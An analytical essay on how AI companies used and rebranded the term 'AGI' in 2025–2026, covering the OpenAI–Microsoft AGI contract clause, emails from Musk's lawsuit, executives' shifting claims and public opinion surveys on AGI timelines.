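Suleyman, who had left DeepMind and now ran Microsoft's consumer AI business, began talking about "humanist superintelligence" within days of Zuckerberg's interview, and on 6 November 2025 he announced a team to build it. Microsoft defined it as very advanced AI that always works in service of "people and humanity more generally", and contrasted it with an unlimited, highly autonomous entity. Fortune (2025) called the label "better marketing than science" because no superintelligence existed and scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one.

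*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) placed this goal far beyond AGI, so Microsoft had announced a harder goal than AGI in much gentler language. The new website had the heading "Approachable Intelligence", soft colours and paintings of nature.

Amazon settled on "useful general intelligence", which it described as "AI that makes us smarter and gives us more agency". It stressed practical systems that make its customers more productive, a standard broad enough that a decent office assistant might meet it.

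A system could easily satisfy Amazon's description and fall far short of Amodei's, so The Verge seems wrong to conclude that all these phrases mean essentially the same thing as AGI. Meta's "personal", Microsoft's "humanist" and Amazon's "useful" are all promises about how the AI will treat its user, whereas the charter's definition encourages readers to imagine a machine that does their job better than they do.

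### Why they changed the word

The executives' explanation was that nobody agreed on what AGI meant. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said he tended to avoid conversations about AGI because people's definitions differed so much that the difficulty of the problem "varies by factors of a trillion". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called the term "outdated". These complaints are reasonable, but they would have been just as reasonable in 2018, when OpenAI built its mission around the term, so they don't explain why so many executives lost patience with it in 2025.

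Money may explain some of the timing. Under the AGI clause in their agreements, declaring AGI would have changed what OpenAI and Microsoft were each entitled to, and the companies were renegotiating those terms in 2025. The Verge suggested that the simplest course was to avoid the word. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had an interest in playing AGI down, and he called claims of reaching an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Siegler pointed out that the contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently, and suspected that "humanist superintelligence" was a way back into the most advanced research. But in October 2025 the companies agreed new terms that allowed Microsoft to do so. Suleyman launched his team the following month and kept the label, so by then he must have seen some other advantage in it.

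Fear was another possible reason. The Verge argued that warnings about all-powerful AI were once good publicity because they made the technology sound worth investing in, but that the public had since soured on them. Altman seems to have come to a similar view. In August 2026 he regretted making AI seem "scary", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*.

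Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, gave a more hostile explanation. He told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation while still building increasingly powerful systems, and that it suited the companies to discuss AGI privately with their investors. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, was less interested in the motive and thought that what the companies were building was dangerous whatever they called it.

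Tegmark could be right about the effect, since it is harder to write a law about something its makers decline to define. His account of Altman's intentions is less convincing, because in 2025 Altman was still publicly predicting that AI would surpass people by 2030, which someone trying to calm regulators would be unlikely to do.

AI executives talked about AGI with less enthusiasm after a disappointing product. The simplest explanation came from sceptics of the technology, who mistook that product's failings for the technology's limits. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* argued early that year that the companies were backing away from the term because large language models could not get to AGI. If so, the companies should have gone on avoiding the term. Instead, OpenAI's leaders used it more as 2026 went on, and the company's models became much more capable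 over the same months.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind kept the term AGI, and its researchers had been trying to define it more precisely. In November 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues published *Levels of AGI*, which ranks systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. It classes a general system as "emerging AGI" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and it puts ChatGPT in that group. Higher levels compare systems with skilled adults, and the highest, "superhuman", is for systems that outperform everybody. By this scheme a weak form of AGI already existed in 2023, but hardly anyone treated the paper as an announcement that AGI had arrived.

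*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper the company published in April 2025, says that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks could plausibly exist by 2030. Much of the paper is about the harm such AI might do, through misuse by people or by pursuing aims its developers never intended. Because the forecast includes both a date and a standard, people in 2030 will be able to argue on fairly clear terms about whether it came true.

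Hassabis is much less precise in interviews, where "on the cusp" could mean two years or ten. He has also said that society isn't ready for AGI and that the thought keeps him up at night. The tone differs from OpenAI's launch-day language, but the statements are no easier to test. The contrast between the companies is partly due to the setting, since people are more careful in research papers than in front of reporters, and OpenAI publishes careful papers too. But no Google executive said at a Gemini launch what OpenAI's president said at the Astra launch.

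### From "whooshing by" to "the AGI era"

Altman first spoke of AGI as already reached in December 2025, on the Big Technology Podcast. He proposed that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by", and added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs." He said it hadn't changed the world much but would in the long term. According to the transcript in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he also regretted that "we never defined that", but OpenAI had defined it in 2018 and again in 2023.

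He wanted to move on to superintelligence, which would give OpenAI a new goal after AGI, and this time he offered a definition. A system would qualify when it could do a better job than any person as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory, even if the person had AI to help. This standard is demanding and far more concrete than "generally smarter than humans".

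Early in 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". The Verge's item on the exchange, which also appears on Techyes as *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, does not explain what he meant by "spiritual".

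In March OpenAI reportedly renamed its product organisation "AGI Deployment". The source is gentic.news' *OpenAI Renames Product Org to 'AGI Deployment'* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, so the claim needs better confirmation. If it is true, OpenAI named the department that ships its ordinary products after its long-term goal.

The forecasts resumed in about April, when Brockman said in an interview excerpted by Versolexis that it was "extremely clear" that AGI would come within the next couple of years. He expected it to still be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In July Altman told another podcast that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6, was near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese account, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In August he told TIME that he expected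 OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reported. He also thought that OpenAI's next model, Astra, would invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

Taken in order, these remarks do not describe steady progress toward a goal. In December Altman suggested that AGI had already gone by. Over the next eight months he and Brockman said that it would come within a couple of years, then that it was very close, then that it would be ready by Christmas. Each statement may have been sincere, and the speakers may have meant different things by AGI. But a listener who took them all at face value would have heard OpenAI predict the arrival of something its chief executive had said was already built.

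In an interview that the Sources podcast released on 1 September 2026 (the date given in its *Trailer*), Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun.

Brockman went further at the briefing than that phrase suggests. "I think we're there," he said, in a remark Constantin quoted from the Washington Post, though he left readers to decide for themselves. He thought that when people looked back in a couple of years and asked when AGI had been created, the answer would be "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported his admission that he had once expected a single big moment, but that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces. For Brockman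 the important change was that Astra could operate a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. He had been thinking about this since he started at OpenAI in 2015.

When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman, the company's president, said it didn't need to because the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. A year earlier, the same remark from him could have had legal consequences. Siegler thought it was a flippant way to treat the idea and would do nothing to calm a growing backlash against AI.

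OpenAI did not put any of this in writing on the day. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, subtitled "A new generation of intelligence", is long and boastful, with dozens of test scores and praise from customers, but the term "AGI" appears only in the names of the ARC-AGI tests. So the most famous statement any lab has made about AGI's arrival consists of one executive's spoken remarks, and he hedged nearly all of them.

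Most people heard about the GPT-6 Astra launch from the press, which led with the remarks about AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) put Brockman's closing line in the headline and attributed it to the company, though it reported further down that he was giving a personal belief. The articles also defined AGI differently. Constantin gave OpenAI's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans". Forlini gave it as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is not what the charter says. Information Age quoted both of OpenAI's own definitions. Readers of any of these stories would have learned that AGI might be here, but they would have come away with different ideas of what it was.

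A few days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells OpenAI many of its chips, wrote on social media, without the hedges, that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Nvidia earns more when people believe that AI is worth any amount of computing power, so Huang is far from a neutral witness, though that doesn't make him wrong.

### "Super intelligence" becomes official

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump invited the heads of the AI industry to lunch at the White House. *Bend the Knee* (Strange, 2026) lists Musk, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Amodei and Brockman among the guests, along with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Trump declared that artificial intelligence would now be called "Super Intelligence", and signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to make the change.

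Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the new label, "superintelligence", as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to improve AI's poor reputation. It is a strange choice for that purpose, because for most of its history in this field the word has referred to what people worried about AI fear most.

Within a fortnight, Siegler (2026) argued in *SIgh* that the term had become a test of loyalty. He thought executives had little choice but to use it, because those who refused risked being treated as enemies, which would harm their companies and shareholders. By 12 October, Pearl (2026), in *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say ‘Super Intelligence’*, had sorted them into those who had adopted the term and those who had not.

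Pearl objected that superintelligence is a completely different concept from AI. Tewari's *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* (2026) added that AI is the settled name of a scientific field with seventy years of societies, journals and conferences. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) treated the order as the latest step in a three-year branding exercise, in which the people who stand to profit from AI keep attention on its future and away from its present problems.

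Read literally, the order makes even the ordinary AI that federal agencies use, such as software that sorts documents, "super intelligence." The companies' own substitute terms named something that didn't exist yet. It has also become harder to infer an executive's views from his choice of words. Before September 2026, a lab chief who talked about superintelligence was probably describing his plans or forecasts. Since then, he may only be trying to stay on good terms with the president.

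Altman and Brockman still use the term in its older sense. On 30 November 2026 they proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with each limit to be passed only after a lab had shown that its safeguards were good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The measure they suggested, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is how well a model predicts text. A lab can calculate this without deciding what AGI means or whether it arrived in September.

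## Contracts, investment and testimony: what the word was used for

From July 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which Microsoft would have lost rights worth billions of dollars if AGI arrived. The contract, the investments around it and the emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are the best evidence on whether AGI was a sincere goal, a way to raise money and sell products, or both. The people involved were either risking money or writing in private, so they had less reason to perform than they did in interviews.

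### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" for Microsoft to sell. The term "pre-AGI" meant that Microsoft was buying rights to what OpenAI made before AGI and would have no claim on AGI itself.

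OpenAI described two rather different machines that summer. In the announcement, Brockman described a system with world-class expertise in more subjects than any person could learn, and compared it to a tool with "the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". The 36-page contract stayed secret until it became a trial exhibit in 2026. It used the charter's definition of AGI, but in the singular, as one "highly autonomous system", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A system with the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach might well have failed to meet that definition, which required outperforming people at most valuable work, because few people are paid to do physics or compose music.

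In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI, the six members of its non-profit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licence would not cover the new system, only earlier technology. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission, because Microsoft wanted profits and the board's duty was to the mission.

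That same month the board fired Altman, and Microsoft helped choose the new board. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit, reports that Nadella, Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott and its president Brad Smith vetted candidates by text message while Altman negotiated his return. Scott's response to one was "Strong strong no." Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it was helping to pick the people who could end its licence. GeekWire's account does not mention the clause, and Microsoft had many other reasons to care who ran its partner.

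OpenAI presented the clause as a safeguard, a way to leave AGI to the non-profit "and the rest of humanity". If OpenAI had thought of AGI purely as a slogan, it would have had little reason to insist on this. But Microsoft conceded little by agreeing to it in 2019, when both sides thought AGI was remote. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", and that the company accepted it because it was so far behind on AI.

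### The profit test

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second threshold, called "sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits owed to investors. The AI did not need to have earned the money yet, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. Under OpenAI's profit cap, Microsoft could receive at most $92 billion at the time. The best public account is The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information.

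The Information first reported the test in December 2024 and put the total owed to the earliest investors at about $100 billion. It wrote that AGI would be achieved "only" when OpenAI's systems could generate that sum (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). So the two accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced the charter's definition or was added to it.

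The $100 billion profit figure came from the financing, but many people took it to be OpenAI's secret definition of AGI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) found the same $92 billion in Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, as the return it hoped to make on an investment of about $13 billion. It is reasonable for exclusive rights to end once an investor can be paid in full. The test is a poor measure of intelligence, though, because a narrow program that was brilliant at trading shares might have passed it, while a machine that could do any human job might have failed if equally good rivals drove its price down.

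### From the board to a panel, and then to nothing

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure so that it could eventually sell shares to the public, and it needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft withheld consent, partly because it wanted the clause removed. OpenAI's executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could outdo an advanced human programmer. That would have been a bold argument under the contract's original definition, since programming is a small part of all valuable work. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold.

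OpenAI (2025) announced a settlement with Microsoft on 28 October, under which Microsoft would own about 27% of the restructured company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI had previously been able to decide alone when to declare AGI, and Microsoft had reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). The settlement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would choose the experts or what they would test.

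In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. They later announced a new agreement. OpenAI (2026) published the terms in a post dated 27 April, and Microsoft published them in the same words. Neither post contains the term AGI.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
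|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended at once |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

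Willison concluded from the last phrase that the AGI clause was dead. Brockman's remark at the Astra launch, that declaring AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, supports this conclusion. Neither company explained what became of the rule on research methods, which the public terms leave unclear.

### What the vagueness cost

The companies had tied a large and growing sum to an event they couldn't recognise. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and those payments would have largely stopped if AGI arrived. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compared the clause with catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pay investors to take on the risk of a rare disaster. Early bonds had opaque terms, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what was covered. Issuers have since moved towards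 triggers that anybody can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Drug companies similarly make part of some merger payments depend on whether the US regulator approves a medicine by a certain date.

No instrument measures AGI, so OpenAI and Microsoft could only bargain over it, and they had reason to disagree about how close it was. OpenAI's bargaining position improved whenever AGI looked near, because Microsoft then had more to fear, though declaring AGI would probably have meant a lawsuit with Microsoft, its biggest backer. Nadella gained from setting a very high standard, and proposed 10% annual growth in the world economy as the real test. Anyone reading what either company's leaders said about AGI in 2025 has to allow for these incentives.

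The term AGI had helped to explain why OpenAI needed billions of dollars, but the clause could also put off new investment. In December 2024, Data Center Dynamics reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI was considering dropping it so that Microsoft would invest more. Altman told a New York Times conference that if the founders had known how much capital they would need, they "would have picked a different structure".

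### Did the word raise the money?

The fullest argument that it did is Merchant's *AI Generated Business* (2024), a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Merchant, a technology journalist, set out to explain the business models of generative AI companies and decided he first had to explain how they used the idea of AGI. He used OpenAI as his case study and built a timeline of its announcements from 2015 to 2024, noting how it described its goal and what was happening in the business at each date. He drew mainly on blog posts, press reports and emails that were already public.

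Merchant's best evidence is an interview from spring 2019, in which the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. Altman said nobody at OpenAI had any idea. The only plan he described was a "soft promise" to investors that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". The audience laughed, and Altman said he really believed it.

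Merchant argues that OpenAI used the term most when it was raising money or wanted to remind journalists of the stakes. It published the charter shortly after Musk left in 2018 and put AGI in the headline of the Microsoft deal in 2019. In May 2024, after a run of scandals that included Scarlett Johansson's complaint that the company had imitated her voice, it announced that it was training a new model "on our path to AGI". That July it introduced its five levels of progress, which it planned to share with investors. Merchant thinks the term also helped with recruitment, because it suggested a purpose nobler than profit, and with sales. He writes that executives have long dreamed of a fully automated factory and that OpenAI was offering them something similar for the office.

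The timeline is useful, but it does not support all of this. OpenAI was raising money, or about to, for much of the period, so most of its announcements would fall near a financing deal whatever words they contained. Merchant would also have needed to count its uses of AGI in months with no deal nearby. He mentions a large exception himself, which is that OpenAI's statement on its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in January 2023 did not refer to AGI. His conclusion that by 2024 AGI was purely a marketing term, cut off from research, is wrong, since Google DeepMind's researchers had published *Levels of AGI* only months before. He also cites the name of a customer-service start-up, MavenAGI, but that shows only that one company found the term appealing.

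Microsoft's own emails are now available as evidence of what persuaded it. In January 2018, when OpenAI wanted more cheap computing, Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that on a visit a year earlier he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI. One reason for staying on good terms was that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon". Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) also concluded from the emails that OpenAI's early work had not impressed Microsoft.

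Microsoft had changed its mind by the summer of 2019. Microsoft (2019) told the public that the partnership would "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence". In private, Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models, and Nadella forwarded the email as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. Nadella later testified that OpenAI's work on large language models had persuaded him and Scott. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected Microsoft to make its money mainly by selling cloud computing. She also doubted that the profit cap, which was larger than the value of most public companies, was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic".

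Microsoft made its later investments for more ordinary commercial reasons. It put in up to $2 billion in 2021 without announcing it, so it cannot have been seeking publicity about AGI. During the negotiations, Altman had told Microsoft executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that by 2022 the goal staff mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had said they needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment, which might be as large as $10 billion.

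More than three-quarters of the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft invested therefore came in a round that depended on revenue. The wider market followed a similar pattern. Merchant cites OECD figures showing that venture investment in generative AI rose from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $17.8 billion in 2023. OpenAI had already been talking about AGI for years, and the obvious new event was ChatGPT.

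The word may still have mattered. Musk's lawyers chose the documents that GeekWire examined, and executives justifying a purchase to a finance chief will naturally write about cloud revenue. The mission may also have attracted the researchers who built the models that Microsoft wanted. Altman also kept using AGI to explain why OpenAI would need more money. When the Financial Times asked him in 2023 whether Microsoft would invest further, he said he hoped so, because there was "a lot of compute to build out between here and AGI". Investors had a reason to pay for the products, but OpenAI could use AGI to justify asking for more because no product it had sold so far would complete the mission.

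### What the founders told each other

The lawsuit also made public much of what OpenAI's founders wrote before the company had a product to sell. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the exhibits one by one.

In late 2015 Musk wanted OpenAI's launch announcement to appeal to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". In another email he wrote that the announcement's "whole point" was to attract talented people. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new Nvidia supercomputer, describing it as a non-profit "with the goal of developing safe AGI". Huang promised OpenAI one of the first. Musk was thus using the term AGI to win over a supplier two years before OpenAI used it in its charter.

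The emails from 2017 are harder to explain as salesmanship. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company in which, by one proposal, Musk would hold 51.2% of the shares. In August, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever would not accept any arrangement that gave one person absolute control of AGI. In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they feared a structure that gave him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared Hassabis would create. They offered to give up equity and to make themselves easy to fire if he would work with them on other terms.

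Brockman and Sutskever were trying to stop Musk from taking control, and an argument about dictatorship helped them, so even these emails are not disinterested. But they were writing to colleagues who knew the technology as well as they did, and they expected those colleagues to take the possibility seriously. It seems very likely that Brockman and Sutskever took it seriously too.

They were less sure about Altman. In the same message they told him that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. In 2017, then, OpenAI's own founders were asking each other whether AGI was a sincere goal, and these two could not answer that question about Altman, whom they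 worked with every day.

In court, the former partners described the same history to suit their cases. Musk testified that the founders had intended the for-profit arm to have capped profits and to cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman said the co-founders had agreed that nobody should control AGI alone, but that Musk wanted to (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). The 2017 emails support Altman on that point. But Musk runs a competing lab, and Altman was defending his company against a claim that could have undone its restructuring.

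In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said it had had "one mission" since December 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. Its public announcement that month did not mention AGI. The Verge lists an exhibit, a certificate of incorporation filed on 8 December 2015, that gives OpenAI's purpose as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This wording is nearly identical to that of OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the exhibit may be a later, amended version that still carries the original filing date. Altman's June 2015 email about building "the first general AI" is better evidence that the ambition was there at the start.

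### Rivals who call it marketing

Dario Amodei has said of AGI that he has "always thought of it as a marketing term." His view carries more weight than most because he was a senior researcher at OpenAI when it wrote its charter and signed the Microsoft deal, and could see how the company used the word. He left in December 2020, reportedly over concerns about the Microsoft partnership. He now competes with OpenAI, and he raises money with forecasts at least as dramatic as Altman's.

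Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, have also dismissed AGI as marketing. Li's own start-up, World Labs, builds models that understand three-dimensional space, and she benefits if investors doubt that the chatbot companies are close to general intelligence. Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, and would lose sales if they waited for a machine that made its software unnecessary. Neither Li nor Benioff worked at OpenAI, so they are judging the word's effect from outside and cannot tell us what the company's founders believed.

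These remarks are consistent with the 2017 emails. Brockman and Sutskever could believe in AGI in private while the company used the term to attract money and staff, and their belief probably made its pitch more persuasive. On this evidence, AGI was both a goal and a commercial tool, and its commercial use grew as OpenAI needed more money and had more to sell.

### AGI before courts and regulators

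Musk's first lawsuit, in 2024, alleged that OpenAI had reached AGI with GPT-4, a model it had licensed to Microsoft. The complaint, published by HackerNoon, quoted a research paper in which Microsoft's own scientists wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Musk's lawyers used this claim to argue that Microsoft had no right to the model. OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024). Musk's position was awkward too, since outside court he was predicting that AGI might arrive in 2025 or 2026.

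No judge or jury decided the point. When the later version of the case went to trial in 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as Michigan Public (2026) reported on 18 May. Fortune (2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The trial produced a great deal of evidence about what the founders meant by AGI, but neither the jury nor the judge made a finding on it.

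No regulator appears to have treated a claim about AGI as false advertising or as a misleading statement to investors. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and halt new GPT models, but its request was about missing safeguards. US law generally punishes advertisers for false statements of fact but not for vague boasts. AGI's vague meaning, which made it a bad contract term, may therefore protect companies that use it in advertising.

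Investors have a stronger claim to know what AGI means when money depends on it. In February 2026 Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment would depend on OpenAI either selling shares to the public or reaching an AGI milestone. GeekWire then read Amazon's filing with the US securities regulator, which names two events that would oblige Amazon to pay, a public share offering and a "Mandatory Funding Event". The public version of the filing omits the definition of the second event.

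Altman told CNBC at the time that OpenAI was not "doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone was something other than AGI, but his answer does not rule out a payment that starts when AGI is reached. If AGI is the milestone, a declaration that it has been reached could oblige Amazon to pay the $35 billion within five business days. The commitment runs until the end of 2028, and in the meantime Amazon's shareholders cannot know whether the contract mentions AGI or how it defines the term.

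## Surveys: what the public thinks AGI is and when it expects it

Even with lawyers and a written definition, OpenAI and Microsoft had no way to tell when AGI had arrived. Pollsters have asked members of the public, who have had neither, when they expect it. In mid-2023, the median answer among American adults was in two years.

### Two years to AGI, five to human-level AI

That figure comes from the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a New York research group, runs to study how people regard machines that might have minds. The group questioned 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group recruited people through commercial online panels, removed anyone who failed an attention check and weighted the answers to match the census. The margin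 of error was about three percentage points.

The researchers asked, "If you had to guess, how many years from now do you think that...?", completing the question with the arrival of AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. People could type a number, or answer that it had already happened or never would. Among those who did not choose "never", the median was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

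The answers put AGI three years before human-level AI. Researchers usually use "AGI" to mean AI that is at human level, so people who all used the term that way would not have given these answers. The Sentience Institute took the answers fairly literally and concluded that the median adult expects AI to become general first, and to match and then exceed human ability soon afterwards.

Agüera y Arcas also thinks that generality came before human-level skill, so a version of this view is defensible. Respondents who had recently used a chatbot that would discuss anything, often badly, might have reached the same conclusion. Forecasters on Metaculus drew a similar distinction in December 2023, expecting "weak" AGI in 2026 and full AGI in August 2032. The public's estimate of two years was much closer to the forecast for weak AGI.

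But most respondents probably had nothing so careful in mind. The researchers defined "robots/AIs" and "large language models" for them but deliberately left AGI undefined, to learn what people took it to mean. Anyone who had never heard the term had to guess its meaning from the words. "Human-level" and "superintelligence" both indicate how capable the machine must be, but "artificial general intelligence" could easily be read as "AI in general", and someone who read it that way would naturally have expected it very soon.

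The lack of a "not sure" option probably affected the forecasts too. In the main AIMS survey that spring, 39% of people said they weren't sure whether any existing AI was sentient. The forecasting question required people like that to type a number or pick "already" or "never", and many of them probably typed a small round number. The median forecast for sentient AI was also five years, the same as for AI as clever as a person and for AI far cleverer than that. This suggests that people tended to answer "five years" to any question about futuristic AI rather than make three separate forecasts.

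Leaving out the people who said "never" also makes the medians earlier, though perhaps not by much. For sentient AI, 10% chose "never", and dropping them moves the median from the 50th person in every hundred to the 45th, counting from the earliest forecast.

The two-year median is poor evidence that the labs had talked the public into expecting AGI soon, because in mid-2023 the public expected it sooner than most of the labs' public statements implied. OpenAI's post of February 2023 gave no date, and Altman did not suggest 2025 until late 2024.

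Nearly 63% of the same respondents supported a ban on "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 64% supported a ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans. The second proposal did not mention AGI and was slightly more popular, so the term seems to have added little support. People were probably responding to "smarter than humans" in both cases.

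### When pollsters describe the machine

In March 2023, just before the AIMS survey, the British research firm Public First polled 2,052 US adults online. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reported when respondents expected a "human level artificial general intelligence (AGI)". This phrase combines human-level AI and AGI, two milestones that AIMS respondents expected three years apart.

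The survey's summary and main text give different figures. In the summary, 28% of respondents believed that human-level AGI already existed, and on average respondents expected it to arrive between 2023 and 2029. In the main text, the share is 21% and the median falls in the 2030s. The difference is probably due to people who answered "don't know". If they were a quarter of the sample, 21% of everybody would be 28% of those with an opinion, and leaving them out could also bring the median forward. It is safer to say that between a fifth and just over a quarter of American adults thought human-level AGI had already arrived.

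The respondents' modest standards may help explain why some believed in March 2023 that AGI had already arrived. When Dupont and colleagues asked what would make a machine as clever as a person, the most popular answer, at 47%, was the ability to hold a conversation. Creativity came next, at 43%, followed by discovering a new scientific idea, at 40%. ChatGPT had been public for less than four months, and a third of the sample had used it. Someone who judged by conversation could have concluded after one evening with ChatGPT that AGI had arrived, without hearing anything from Altman.

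The same Americans underrated AI in other ways. Only 54% thought it could play chess at a human level, a quarter of a century after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. This suggests that the labs did not simply inflate the public's idea of AI.

YouGov polled 2,082 adults in Britain online from 1 to 4 December 2023. Of these, 43% thought human-level AI would make society worse and 26% thought it would make it better. Half expected it to be good for businesses, while 57% thought it would be bad for workers. YouGov began its article with Altman's prediction that AGI would be "the most powerful technology yet invented", and treated AGI and human-level AI as the same thing.

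YouGov also asked Britons how comfortable they would be with AI at different levels of ability. For AI less intelligent than the average person, 47% were comfortable and 38% were not. For human-level AI the figures were 37% and 50%, and for AI more intelligent than the average person they were 26% and 60%. Discomfort rose with each step in ability, so respondents took in the descriptions. That makes their answers easier to interpret than a date for an undefined "AGI", but because YouGov supplied the descriptions, the answers don't show what Britons thought the term meant.

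From 16 to 20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens whether AI currently thinks better or worse than the average person. The answers were 33% better, 25% about the same and 29% worse. On this evidence, about 58% of Americans believed AI already thought at least as well as the average person, six weeks before Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era".

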